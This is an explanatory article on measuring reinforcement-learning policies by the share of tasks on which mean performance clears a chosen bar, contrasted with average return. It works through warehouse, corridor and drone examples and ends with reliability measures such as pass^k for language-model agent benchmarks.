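# The probability that a policy's performance falls below a chosen threshold across a distribution of tasks

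## Policies, tasks and average return

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error, using a numerical score of how well it is doing. People who use such a program usually want to know how well it will perform in settings where it hasn't been tried. One measure is the probability that its performance falls below a chosen threshold across the range of settings where it may have to work. A much more common measure is its average performance over the same range.

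### One robot in one warehouse

Suppose a robot carries parcels from pickup stations to chutes on a warehouse floor. The robot and its control software are the agent. Everything else, including the floor, the other robots and the stream of parcels, is the environment. At each moment the environment is in some state, which includes where the robot is, whether it is carrying a parcel, which chute it must reach and what is in its way. The agent takes an action, such as moving forward, turning or waiting. The environment then changes to a new state, partly by chance, and the agent receives a reward, which is a number the designers assign to that kind of event. In this example, the reward could be 1 for each parcel delivered and 0 for anything else.

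A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. It can be random, for instance going left 70% of the time and waiting 30% of the time. One run of the policy from start to end, in this case one shift, is called a rollout or episode, and the total reward from that run is the return. Researchers often discount later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t with γ slightly below 1, so that even an endless run has a finite total. For the robot, the return can simply be the number of parcels per shift.

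The standard formal model of all this is the Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" means that the chances of what happens next depend only on the present state and action, and the route by which the robot got there makes no difference. In one line:

M = (X, A, P, ρ, r, γ, H)

The symbols stand for the possible states, the possible actions, the probabilities of moving between states, the probability of starting in each state, the reward rule, the discount factor and the rollout length.

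The same policy on the same floor will still produce different returns on different shifts, because robots jam and orders surge. Task-level performance, written J, is the mean of that spread:

J(π, M) = E[return of one rollout of policy π in M]

E stands for expectation, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The mean of actual rollouts approaches it as the number of rollouts grows. J can also describe something other than parcels, such as the probability of success if the designers score each rollout 1 for success and 0 for failure. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which an agent must survive five steps in a corridor and slips at each step with probability p. There J = (1 − p)^5, which is about 0.90 when p is 0.02 and about 0.33 when p is 0.2.

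J averages out single bad shifts, which is what the operator of a robot that stays in one place wants. The same paper gives the example of an industrial robot that occasionally slips in a new warehouse. The operator can tolerate the slips as long as the long-run throughput is high enough.

### Many warehouses, one policy

A task here is a complete environment with its own dynamics, goal and starting conditions, which is the whole of M in the notation above. A second warehouse is therefore a second task, however similar it is to the first. *DeepFleet* (2025), an Amazon Robotics paper on models that forecast the movements of robot fleets, describes how real warehouse floors differ. The company has hundreds of warehouses with diverse layouts. On its storage floors, robots carry whole shelves, and the areas where those shelves stand restrict the robots' movement. On its sortation floors, robots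 carry single packages, and congestion can build up when demand for certain drop-off points spikes.

Tasks can also vary with the weather. In the main example of *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024), a drone must reach a target zone without hitting obstacles, and each setting of wind strength and direction gives a different MDP. Each new day therefore brings a new task. In light wind, the drone can safely fly the short route between the obstacles. A policy that must also cope with strong wind may take a longer detour every day, even when the wind is light.

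Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give two reasons not to train a fresh policy for each task. Learning on the spot often takes too much data or is too unsafe, so most of the training has to happen beforehand, often in simulation. Where the stakes are high, people will also want to verify or audit the policy, and they would probably have to repeat this expensive process after every update. A single policy therefore has to serve all the tasks, though it may use its memory of the current rollout to work out what sort of floor it is on.

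The task distribution, D, gives the probability of each task. Each rollout uses a single task drawn from D. Sometimes D is known exactly, as in Procgen, a suite of video games for testing learned policies that generates each level from a number called a seed. The usual test, as Kirk and colleagues describe it, trains a policy on 200 levels and then scores it on the full range of seeds, all equally likely. Nobody can write down D for warehouses, so the 2026 paper by Schnitzer and colleagues allows it to be arbitrary and entirely unknown.

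Most of the statistics in this field assumes that the tasks sampled from D are independent and identically distributed. Identically distributed means that every draw follows the same probabilities D. Independent means that the result of one draw has no influence on the next, as with repeated rolls of a die. Ten warehouses that one firm built to a single plan would not be independent, since an awkward corner in the plan would appear in all ten. A thousand shifts in one warehouse give a very precise estimate of J for that warehouse, but they count as only one task sampled from D. The test data in *DeepFleet* cover seven days on seven floors that were kept out of training. If a task is a floor, the sample contains seven tasks, even though the data include a great deal of robot traffic.

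### Averaging twice

Average return is the mean of J over the task distribution:

average return = E[J(π, M)], with M drawn from D

Kirk and colleagues define the objective of the field in this form. In *Train Hard, Fight Easy*, Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues (2023) also take the policy's value on each task and then average over tasks. Suppose there are three warehouses and a shift is either clear or jammed.

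| Warehouse | Parcels, clear shift | Parcels, jammed shift | Chance of a jam | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 130 | 90 | 25% | 120 |
| Harbour | 120 | 60 | 50% | 90 |
| Old Mill | 60 | 20 | 75% | 30 |

The first average is taken along each row, over how the shift might go. For North, it is 0.75 × 130 + 0.25 × 90 = 120. The second is taken down the last column, over which warehouse the robot might get. If the three warehouses are equally likely, the average return is (120 + 90 + 30) / 3 = 80 parcels, which differs from J by at least ten parcels in every warehouse.

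The second step depends on D as much as on the policy. If half the deployments go to North, 30% to Harbour and 20% to Old Mill, the average return rises to 93 although the robot's behaviour is unchanged. A careless test can change the weights unintentionally. With 100 test shifts at North and 10 at each of the others, the mean over all 120 shifts is about 110, because North supplies five sixths of the data. Taking the mean within each warehouse first, then across warehouses, avoids this.

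Average return also differs from the return on an average task. In the corridor example, suppose half the corridors have a slip probability of 0 and the other half 0.4. The average of J over the two kinds of corridor is about 0.54, but a corridor with the average slip probability of 0.2 has J of about 0.33. Testing a policy on one "typical" environment can therefore give a badly wrong estimate even of the average return.

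### Why the average became the usual score

Average return is used largely because it is convenient to compute. Suppose the robot's next move delivers one parcel and then leads, with probability 0.8, to a state from which it will deliver 50 more on average, and otherwise to a state from which it will deliver 20 more on average. Its average from here is 1 + 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 20 = 45. A single number, the average, is enough to summarize what follows each possible next state. Equations of this form are called Bellman equations, and a program can find the best action in every state by solving them backwards from the end of the shift.

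Calculating the chance of delivering at least 45 parcels in the same way requires the chance of at least 44 from each next state, then the chance of at least 44 or 43 from the states after those, and so on, so a single number per state no longer suffices. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) shows that, among measures that apply a fixed function to the return and then take the expectation, this step-by-step method can exactly optimise only the plain average and an exponential variant of it. No comparable shortcut is known for quantiles (the return that a given share of rollouts fails to exceed) or tail averages. Approximations exist, and Marthe and colleagues prove error bounds for some of them, but the average needs no approximation when the MDP is small and fully known.

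Their result concerns the return within one decision process, but it carries over to many tasks through a construction in the survey by Kirk and colleagues. The construction adds the warehouse's name to the state, draws that name from D at the start of each rollout, and keeps it fixed until the end. The whole collection of warehouses is then one large decision process, and the average return over tasks is the expected return in that process. An algorithm made for a single environment can therefore train on the collection with the same objective, although the problem gets harder if the policy cannot observe the name.

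Training on the average also uses all the data. Greenberg and colleagues point out that the standard way of training for the worst tasks runs the policy on a batch of tasks and then learns only from the lowest-scoring ones, which is 5 tasks out of every 100 if the target is the worst 5%. Their own method avoids much of this waste by selecting hard tasks and training on them more often, but this makes it more complicated than training on the average.

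The average is just as easy to estimate, by drawing some tasks, running the policy once on each, and taking the mean of the returns. One shift gives a poor estimate of J for its warehouse, but the errors tend to cancel out across warehouses, and the estimate of the average has no systematic error. Using four times as many tasks roughly halves the typical error. We don't need to know J for any particular warehouse, which saves a lot of time when each rollout takes a working day.

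Sometimes the average return is the right objective. If a company runs 300 warehouses drawn from D and cares only about the total number of parcels, the expected total per shift is 300 times the average return, so the policy with the highest average is best. Poor performance in one warehouse matters only because of the parcels it fails to deliver, and good performance in another can make up for them.

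Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that maximising the expected sum of a reward signal captures everything people mean by goals and purposes. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling and colleagues, 2022) sets out the requirements that goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold, rather than confirming or refuting it outright. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) reaches a compatible result. It starts from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the usual consistency conditions on choices between gambles, and shows that summed reward can express a person's preferences only if those preferences also satisfy an additivity axiom, roughly that what has already happened does not change how much the rest counts. An operator who would close a warehouse after a poor month has goals that a count of parcels leaves out, although a different reward might capture them.

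The habit has lasted nonetheless. In *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025), tasks differ in physical properties such as gravity and friction, and the stated goal is to maximize expected return over test tasks drawn from a distribution.

### What the average leaves open

A random variable is a quantity whose value depends on chance. For a fixed policy, J is a random variable because its value is 120, 90 or 30 depending on which warehouse is drawn. J is already an average over shifts within each warehouse, so it varies only with the task drawn.

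The cumulative distribution function of a random variable gives, for any number x, the probability that the variable comes out at x or lower. For J it is

F(x) = Pr[J(π, M) ≤ x], with M drawn from D

With the three warehouses equally likely, F is 0 for any x below 30, jumps to one third at 30 and to two thirds at 90, and reaches 1 at 120. F(90) is two thirds because it includes Harbour, where J is exactly 90, but the share of warehouses strictly below 90 is one third. When J has a continuous distribution across tasks, an exact tie has probability zero, so the probability of being at or below a level equals the probability of being strictly below it. The survival function gives the same information as the probability that J is at least a given level.

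Now suppose a second, more cautious policy achieves 84 parcels at North, 80 at Harbour and 76 at Old Mill. Its average return is 80, the same as the first policy's, but its F rises from 0 to 1 between 76 and 84, while the first policy's rises between 30 and 120. If a floor needs 70 parcels a shift to pay for its robot, the second policy is good enough on all three floors, and the first falls short on at least one. An operator comparing the averages would miss this difference. The operator needs to know on how many tasks each policy is good enough.

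## The share of tasks on which a policy reaches a bar

Suppose 70 parcels a shift is the least that pays for a robot. A level of this kind is a bar, B. The user chooses it, and it applies to J, the policy's mean performance on one task. For a given policy and task distribution, the share of tasks on which the policy reaches the bar is

S(B) = Pr[J(π, M) ≥ B], with M drawn from D

The risk at the bar is the share of tasks on which the policy falls short:

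R(B) = Pr[J(π, M) < B] = 1 − S(B)

If the three warehouses are equally likely, the policy that delivers 120, 90 and 30 parcels has S(70) = 2/3 and R(70) = 1/3. The cautious policy, which delivers 84, 80 and 76, has S(70) = 1 and R(70) = 0.

These quantities have several names. In the 2026 paper with the corridor example, Schnitzer and colleagues call S(B) the "safety" of the policy at level B. This is a narrow use of the word, because if J counts parcels, a robot that delivers many of them while scraping the shelves has high safety. In the earlier paper with the drone example, Schnitzer and colleagues call R(B) the "violation risk", where a violation is a performance below the stated guarantee. Statisticians call S the survival function because they often use it to give the share of patients still alive after a certain time, and engineers call it the reliability function.

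A policy still passes a task when its performance J equals the bar B. The 2026 paper also describes the risk as the cumulative distribution function of J at B, which is right only if J does not equal B on any task. For a policy with J = 0.60 on every task, the cumulative distribution function at 0.60 is 1, but the risk at a bar of 0.60 is 0.

### Reading the curve

S(B) is a number for one bar and a curve for all of them, with B along the horizontal axis and the share of tasks up the side. The curve starts at 1, for bars so low that the policy clears them everywhere. It can never rise, since a task that reaches a high bar also reaches every lower one. The drop between two bars is the share of tasks whose performance lies between them:

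S(B₁) − S(B₂) = Pr[B₁ ≤ J < B₂], where B₁ is the lower bar

A flat stretch of the curve means that the policy performs in that range on few or no tasks, and a steep drop means that it performs at nearly the same level on many tasks. Schnitzer and colleagues point this out when they show their curves beside histograms of performance.

For the first warehouse policy, the curve drops by a third just after 30, 90 and 120 parcels and is flat in between. An operator could move the bar anywhere from 40 to 85 without changing the result. Moving it from 88 to 92 cuts the share from two thirds to one third, because Harbour then fails. If the bar is a rough estimate, it helps to check the curve on either side of it.

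Schnitzer and colleagues measured a few points on such a curve in their drone experiments. They tested a policy in 300 sampled wind conditions and set the bar at the worst performance they could establish there, a 0.71 probability of reaching the target without a crash. The policy fell below that bar in 0.3% of 1,000 new conditions. When they raised the bar by disregarding the five worst of the original 300 conditions, the policy fell short in 2.3% of the new ones. Disregarding the ten worst increased this to 5.7%.

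A share can't be interpreted without knowing the bar. In another benchmark from the same paper, a vehicle explores a grid while keeping in touch with a controller over two unreliable channels. Two policies fell below their bars in 0.3% and 0.4% of fresh environments, so both shares are above 99%. But the first policy's bar was a 0.0002 probability of success, and the second's was about 0.78. The first policy almost never completes the task, and it reaches its bar only because the bar is so low.

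### The corridor worked through

In the corridor example J = (1 − p)^5, where p is the chance of a slip at each step. The agent reaches the bar when

(1 − p)^5 ≥ B, which is the same as p ≤ 1 − B^0.2

The bar on performance has become a limit on how slippery the corridor may be, and S(B) is the probability that p lies within this limit. Schnitzer and colleagues draw p from a Gaussian mixture, a blend of several bell curves, and compute the share from its known distribution. A calculation by hand is easier if p is uniform on the interval from 0 to 0.2, meaning that every value in it is equally likely. Then

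S(B) = (1 − B^0.2) / 0.2, for B between 0.33 and 1

The lower limit is the performance in the most slippery corridor, 0.8^5, or about 0.33. Every corridor reaches a bar below that, so S(B) = 1. A corridor reaches a bar of 0.5 if its slip probability is at most 0.129, because the fifth root of 0.5 is about 0.871. The range from 0 to 0.129 covers 65% of the interval from 0 to 0.2.

The average of J over the same corridors is 5 × (1 − 0.8^6) / 6, or about 0.615.

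As an invented alternative to the corridor, suppose the agent can take a detour through a door that is open 60% of the time, however slippery the floor is, and that the agent always succeeds if the door is open. A policy that always takes the detour has J = 0.60 on every task. This is the steady policy in the table.

| Bar B | Highest slip probability that passes | S(B), corridor policy | S(B), steady policy |
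|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 (all pass) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.167 | 0.84 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.129 | 0.65 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.097 | 0.49 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.069 | 0.34 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.021 | 0.10 | 0 |

The corridor policy has a slightly higher average return, 0.615 against 0.60. The steady policy is far better at a bar of 0.5, because it passes on every task while the corridor policy fails on about a third of them. The corridor policy is ahead again at a bar of 0.7, because the steady policy fails on every task.

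The steady policy's curve drops all at once at 0.60, while the corridor policy's curve falls gradually, and fastest at the low end. Raising the bar by 0.01 loses about 2.4% of tasks just above 0.33, but only about 1% close to 1. With a Gaussian mixture whose bell curves lie well apart, the curve would drop steeply for each cluster of corridors and fall more slowly between clusters.

### Crossing curves and dominance

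The corridor and steady curves cross at a bar of 0.60. When two curves cross, which policy ranks higher depends on the bar.

The curves of real learning algorithms often cross. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) plots similar curves, called performance profiles, which show the share of training runs, rather than tasks, that score above each level, pooled over a set of games. For Atari games, the scores were scaled so that random play gets 0 and an average human gets 1. The algorithm IQN seemed better than Rainbow at levels of 2 and above, and worse below 2. Someone who wants human-level play as often as possible would therefore choose Rainbow, while someone who wants a score of at least 2 would choose IQN. The curves of two other algorithms in the same comparison crossed several times.

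If the curves don't cross, the ranking doesn't depend on the bar. Policy A has first-order stochastic dominance over policy B if A's share is at least as high as B's at every bar and higher at one or more. Shortening the slippery part of the corridor to four steps would make J = (1 − p)^4 and raise the share from 0.65 to 0.80 at a bar of 0.5 and from 0.34 to 0.43 at a bar of 0.7. The share would be at least as high at every other bar too, so a user who prefers higher J can choose the shorter corridor without first choosing a bar.

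If A dominates B, A also has the higher average return, and it remains at least as good on average if the user replaces J with any other score that never falls as J rises. A policy can have a higher average without dominating, as the corridor policy does compared with the steady one.

Agarwal and colleagues say that dominance is rare on benchmarks with many tasks. It is easier to find when someone has built the tasks to favour one policy. In a grid world from the 2026 paper by Schnitzer and colleagues, an agent can cross either of two slippery bridges. The slip probability is between 0.2 and 0.3 on the left bridge and between 0 and 0.2 on the right, so the right bridge is never more slippery, although the route over it is longer. The policy that always goes right had the higher safety in their tests.

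Dominance compares shares of tasks, so one policy can dominate another without doing better on every task. Suppose a new warehouse policy delivers 95 parcels at North, 35 at Harbour and 125 at Old Mill, where the old policy delivered 120, 90 and 30. Sorted from lowest to highest, the new results are 35, 95 and 125, and the old ones are 30, 90 and 120. If the warehouses are equally likely, the new policy therefore dominates the old one, even though it does worse at North and much worse at Harbour. S(B) is the share of tasks on which a policy reaches the bar, and it doesn't show which tasks those are. This makes sense for an operator who doesn't yet know where the robot will go, but one who already runs the Harbour floor should look at J for Harbour.

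The result also depends on D. If half the deployments go to North, 30% to Harbour and 20% to Old Mill, the old policy reaches a bar of 60 in 80% of deployments and the new one in 70%. The new policy reaches a bar of 125 in 20% of deployments, and the old one never does. The curves now cross, although J is unchanged in every warehouse.

### The average as the area under the curve

The average return is closely related to S(B). Suppose J lies between 0 and 1, as a success probability does. Take a task with J = 0.6 and move the bar from 0 up to 1. The task passes over a length of 0.6 and fails over the remaining 0.4. So J itself is the length of the range of bars that the task reaches. Written as an integral,

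J = ∫₀¹ [1 if J ≥ B, otherwise 0] dB

Averaging both sides over tasks turns the bracket into the share of tasks that reach B:

E[J] = ∫₀¹ S(B) dB

The average return is the area under the curve, which equals the share S(B) averaged uniformly over all bars from 0 to 1. Ranking policies by average return therefore gives a bar of 0.05 the same weight as a bar of 0.95, even if only one of them matters in the application.

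For the steady policy, the area is a rectangle of height 1 and width 0.60. For the corridor policy, it is a rectangle of height 1 and width 0.328, plus 0.287 under the sloping part, which again gives 0.615. The steady policy has the higher curve between bars of 0.33 and 0.60, by an area of 0.076. The corridor policy has the higher curve above 0.60, by an area of 0.091. The difference between these areas, 0.015, is the corridor policy's lead in average return. The corridor policy is ahead only because of bars above 0.60, which users might never need.

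On the same plot, the area between the curve and a horizontal line at height 1, counted only up to the bar, is the average amount by which tasks miss the bar, with passing tasks counted as zero. Agarwal and colleagues call this quantity the optimality gap and recommend it when improvement beyond a target score matters little. For the corridor policy and a bar of 0.5, it is about 0.032. The 35% of tasks that fall short miss the bar by about 0.09 on average.

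If performance lies between a and b, its average is a plus the area under the curve from a to b. In an appendix to their 2026 paper, Schnitzer and colleagues apply this identity to the returns of single rollouts but omit the a. Their version is correct when the range starts at 0, as it does for the simulated walking robots in their experiments, whose returns run from 0 to 1,000.

### What a known average implies for the share

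Test reports often give only an average, μ. For J between 0 and 1, this limits S(B) on both sides.

To find the lowest possible share, give the tasks as much performance as possible without changing which of them pass. The tasks that reach the bar can score at most 1, and the others score less than B. The average is therefore at most S(B) × 1 + (1 − S(B)) × B. Rearranging gives

S(B) ≥ (μ − B) / (1 − B)

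For the highest possible share, do the opposite. The tasks that reach the bar score at least B and the others at least 0, so the average is at least S(B) × B, and

S(B) ≤ μ / B

The lower limit is useful only when the average is above the bar, and the upper limit only when the average is below it. The corridor policy has an average of 0.615, so its share at a bar of 0.5 must lie between 0.23 and 1. The true share is 0.65. At a bar of 0.7, the share must lie between 0 and 0.88, and the true share is 0.34.

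The limits are wide even when the average is high. Suppose a policy succeeds 95% of the time on average and the user needs at least 90% on each task. The lower limit on the share of tasks that reach the bar is (0.95 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90) = 0.5, so almost half the tasks could fall below the bar. This would happen, for instance, if the policy succeeded 89.9% of the time on 49.5% of tasks, just missing the bar, and always succeeded on the rest. A second policy with the same average could fail completely on 5% of tasks and always succeed on the others, which would make the risk 5%. A third could succeed 95% of the time on every task and have no risk, so the average alone is not enough to tell the three apart.

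The average alone guarantees that 95% of tasks reach 0.90 only if it is at least 0.995, and few policies would have an average that high.

On other scales, if J can't exceed b, the lower limit on the share becomes (μ − B) / (b − B). If no floor can handle more than 150 parcels a shift, an average of 80 guarantees only that at least one floor in eight reaches 70, because a few floors near 150 could make up for many just under 70. If J has no upper limit, the average gives no positive lower limit on the share, since one task with an enormous return can raise the average by any amount.

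### Costs, where lower is better

Some measures improve as they fall, such as the number of steps to a goal, the energy used or the collisions per shift. If C is the policy's expected cost on a task, the two definitions become

S(B) = Pr[C ≤ B] and R(B) = Pr[C > B]

The curve for S now rises with B, because a higher limit on cost is easier to meet. S is also the cumulative distribution function of C, with no correction needed for tasks that land on the bar. Nothing else has to change, because treating −C as the performance and −B as the bar gives back the original definition.

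Schnitzer and colleagues handle costs by reversing the inequalities. One of their benchmarks is a chain of six states. Each action either moves the agent one state forward or sends it back to the start, with probabilities that differ from task to task, and the cost is the expected number of steps to the far end. For their best policy they set the bar at 128 steps, and the policy exceeded it on 0.2% of 1,000 fresh tasks. From their test data alone, they could guarantee with 99% confidence that the share above the bar was no more than 2.7%. A policy they trained by a different method exceeded its bar on a similar share of fresh tasks, 0.3%, but its bar was nearly four times as high, at about 487 steps.

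A user can learn more from an average cost than from an average return with no upper limit. Costs usually can't be negative, so the argument above for the upper limit shows that R(B) is at most the average cost divided by B. If a policy needs 50 steps on average across tasks, at most half the tasks can need more than 100. This bound may still be much too weak for a user who wants 95% of tasks to take under 100 steps.

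The direction of dominance also depends on which curve is plotted. *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recommends plotting a method's performance over a whole family of tasks. Under its rule for scores where lower is better, one method dominates another if its curve lies strictly below the other's. This is correct for curves that show the share of tasks with a cost above each level. S(B), as defined here, gives the share at or below each level, so the better method has the higher curve.

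### Several bars at once

An operator may need at least 70 parcels a shift and also no more than two collisions. The share of tasks that meet both requirements is

S(70, 2) = Pr[J ≥ 70 and C ≤ 2]

Two separate curves are not enough to calculate the share of warehouses where the policy meets both requirements. Suppose it meets the parcel and collision requirements in 90% of warehouses each. The joint share is 90% if both failures occur in the same warehouses, but 80% if they occur in different ones. Multiplying the two figures gives 81%, which assumes that the failures are independent. That assumption is doubtful for warehouses, where a cramped floor could cause both congestion and collisions.

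The joint risk, meaning the risk of failing at least one requirement, is at least the largest of the separate risks and at most their sum. With ten requirements, each at a risk of 5%, the joint risk could be anywhere from 5% to 50%. To guarantee a joint risk of at most 5% from the separate figures, the user would need a risk of 0.5% on each requirement. It is much simpler to check all ten requirements on every test task and count the tasks that pass them all.

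Another way is to build the requirements into the score of each rollout. In the drone example, Schnitzer and colleagues count a flight as a success only if it reaches the target zone without entering an obstacle, and they measure the policy by its probability of success. Their 2026 paper uses more complex requirements for a simulated robot moving among coloured zones. Each task is a logical formula with up to three stages, and each stage names one or two zones to reach and up to three to avoid. J is still a single probability of success, however long the formula is, so the user needs only one bar.

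A bar on the combined score is stricter than two separate bars at the same level. Suppose that on one day the drone reaches the target in 90% of flights and avoids obstacles in 90%. That day meets two separate bars of 0.9, but the share of flights in which the drone does both could be as low as 80%, which fails a combined bar of 0.9. The combined score is better when both things have to go right in the same flight, while separate bars are better when the requirements are for long-run averages, such as throughput and energy use, which don't have to be good on the same shift.

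Taking the smallest margin also reduces separate requirements to one number per task. For the warehouse this is the smaller of J − 70 and 2 − C, and the task passes if the result is at least 0. The units don't affect whether a task passes, but they do matter when comparing the sizes of the margins. The reduction also makes it easier to use existing guarantees. Schnitzer and colleagues prove their results for a single bar and warn that they may not extend to problems with several dimensions. Once the user has fixed both bars, each warehouse has a single margin, so the problem is one-dimensional.

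## What is counted: tasks, rollouts and the task distribution

S(B) is a share of tasks, and it depends only on the policy's mean performance on each one. A similar probability concerns single rollouts. Draw a task from D, run the policy on it once, and check whether the return reaches a level t:

Pr[return of one rollout ≥ t], with the task drawn from D

It is easy to mistake one of these probabilities for the other, and for the same policy they can be far apart.

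### Two policies that succeed half the time

Suppose every rollout has a return of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, so that J is the probability of success on a task. Policy X succeeds half the time on every task. Policy Y always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the rest.

| | Policy X | Policy Y |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that one rollout on a new task succeeds | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| S(0.4) | 1 | 0.5 |
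| S(0.9) | 0 | 0.5 |

A user who needs a success rate of 40% on each task should choose X, and a user who needs 90% should choose Y. With returns of 0 and 1, the rollout-level probability is the average return, which gives no reason to prefer either.

For other kinds of return, the rollout-level probability differs from the average, and it can be higher or lower than the share of tasks whose mean return reaches the level. Under the first warehouse policy, two thirds of warehouses have a mean of at least 70 parcels (S(70) = 2/3), but only half of all shifts reach 70 (every shift at North, half at Harbour and none at Old Mill). Only North has a mean of at least 100, so the share of warehouses at that level is 33%, but 42% of all shifts reach 100 (75% at North, 50% at Harbour and none at Old Mill).

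### Long deployments and single chances

Schnitzer and colleagues recommend the task-level probability when a policy will work repeatedly in the same task. For the warehouse robot that occasionally slips, a requirement on every rollout would be too strict. They recommend the rollout-level probability for one-shot settings where even one failure is unacceptable, such as medical decision-making. A patient who is treated once does not benefit from how well the treatment would have worked on other occasions.

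X and Y are equally good for a single patient about whom nothing else is known, but they differ once the policy gets a second attempt. A retry after a failure works half the time with X and never with Y. However, the first attempt with Y already shows whether the policy works on that task. A warehouse operator could try Y for one shift on each floor and remove it from the floors where it fails.

The difference between X and Y also depends on where the user draws the line between a task and a rollout. Suppose a delivery robot must pass through a door that is locked half the time. The robot is like Y if the door is always locked in some buildings and never in the others, and like X if it is locked on random mornings in every building, even if the robot's control software is identical in both cases.

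A sensible rule is to define the task by whatever stays fixed throughout a deployment and let everything else vary between rollouts. In the drone example, each day's wind defined a new task, which suits a user who needs a good success rate every day. If the drone stays at one site for years, the user could treat the site as the task and let the wind vary between rollouts. A site might then pass with a J of 0.9 even though the drone crashes on every windy day.

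### Why repeated rollouts are weak evidence about new tasks

Rollouts on one task are independent only given that task, so a thousand of them still provide only one sample from the task distribution D. With Y, every rollout after the first is redundant. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that pooling such rollouts as if they were independent gives too much weight to the sampled tasks.

Suppose a tester draws n tasks, runs m rollouts on each and computes the overall success rate. Its variance, which measures how much it would change from one such test to another, is

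Var(J) / n + E[J(1 − J)] / (nm)

More rollouts reduce the term on the right, which is the noise within tasks, but only more tasks reduce the term on the left. With 10 tasks and 100 rollouts on each, the typical error (the square root of the variance) is 0.016 for X and 0.158 for Y. A tester who treated the 1,000 rollouts as independent would report 0.016 for both, which is ten times too small for Y.

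A rollout-level guarantee can use several rollouts per task if the tester treats each task's success rate as one observation. These observations are independent across tasks, and their expected value is the rollout-level probability. The extra rollouts would help a lot for X but not at all for Y. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the case when they conclude that a rollout-level guarantee can use only one rollout per task and so is wasteful.

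One rollout per task is not enough to estimate S(B), however many tasks there are, because X and Y each succeed on about half of them. Two rollouts per task begin to distinguish the policies, because X succeeds on both rollouts for a quarter of the tasks and Y does so for half. A guarantee for S(B) has to account for the limited number of both tasks and rollouts.

### Repeated success in language-model agents

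A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses each step, such as looking up an order or sending a message. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, tested such agents on customer-service requests to a shop and an airline, with another language model playing the customer. They introduced a measure called pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that k independent attempts at a task all succeed, averaged across tasks. As *Beyond pass@1* (2026) notes, this chance on a single task is the success probability multiplied by itself k times. Across tasks it is therefore the mean of J^k:

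pass^k = E[J^k]

An older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which is 1 − E[(1 − J)^k]. X has a pass^3 of 0.125 and a pass@3 of 0.875, while Y has 0.5 for both.

If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, Yao and colleagues estimate the task's contribution to pass^k by dividing the number of ways to choose k attempts from the c successes by the number of ways to choose k from all n attempts. With four successes in five attempts and k = 3, this is 4/10, or 0.4. Cubing the observed success rate of 0.8 would give 0.51, but this method gives estimates that are too high on average.

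In their tests, an agent based on GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single attempts at the shop's tasks, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If its success probability had been 61% on every task, its pass^8 would have been 2%. Its successes were therefore concentrated on some tasks, as Y's are.

The area formula for average return extends to pass^k:

E[J^k] = ∫₀¹ k B^(k−1) S(B) dB

When k is 1, all thresholds have equal weight. As k grows, more of the weight falls on high thresholds, and for k = 20 half of it lies above 0.966. So pass^20 depends mostly on the share of tasks where the policy almost never fails, which makes it the right measure for someone who needs 20 successes in a row. S(0.9) is better for someone who needs a 90% success rate, because a task with J = 0.9 counts fully towards S(0.9) but contributes only 0.12 to pass^20.

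*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test of this kind. It tested 18 language models on 507 office tasks, such as refunds, booking changes and insurance claims, with 20 attempts at each. An attempt counted as a success only if it left the company's records in the correct state. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.50% of attempts, and it solved 47.53% of tasks in all 20 attempts (pass^20). The drop was much larger for Kimi-K3, from 57.37% to 17.60%. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.35% of tasks at least once in 20 attempts, but its pass^20 was 10.93%.

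Some of these pass^20 values may be slightly too high. With 20 attempts per task, Yao and colleagues' estimator is the share of tasks on which all 20 attempts succeeded, so multiplying it by the 507 tasks should give a whole number, but 17.60% of 507 is 89.2. If Li and colleagues instead raised each task's observed success rate to the twentieth power, a task with 19 successes would add 0.36 to the total rather than 0.

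Their results also include two models somewhat like X and Y. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.31% of single attempts, almost the same as Kimi-K3. The standard errors that Li and colleagues report imply that the standard deviation of success rates across tasks was about 0.46 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.35 for Kimi-K3. With 20 attempts per task, it would be about 0.11 for X, purely by chance, and 0.50 for Y. GPT-6 Astra was therefore closer than Kimi-K3 to always or never succeeding on a given task.

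Other tests from 2026 also give results between X and Y:

- *SWE Atlas* (2026), a test of coding agents, found that scores fell two- to threefold from pass@3 to pass^3. For X the fall would be sevenfold, and for Y there would be none.
- In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), which had 17 tasks on simulating physical structures, Claude Opus 5 running in a program called SimpleAgent had a pass@3 of 96.5% and a pass^3 of 77.1%.
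- *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that 19.3% of single attempts passed, and 13.8% of sequences of five attempts passed throughout. Of the 24 tasks that passed at least once, 12 passed every time.
- In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, GPT-6 Astra had the same pass^3 and pass@3 on one group of tasks. It therefore solved each of those tasks three times out of three or not at all.

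Three attempts can't establish that a policy is completely reliable on a task, since a policy passes all three 73% of the time on a task with J = 0.9. Estimates of how often results vary between attempts can also be unstable. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, the score of one model, Sonnet, varied between attempts on 46.0% of 50 tasks. In a separate round with the same settings, it varied on only 25.3% of the 87 tasks that those 50 came from.

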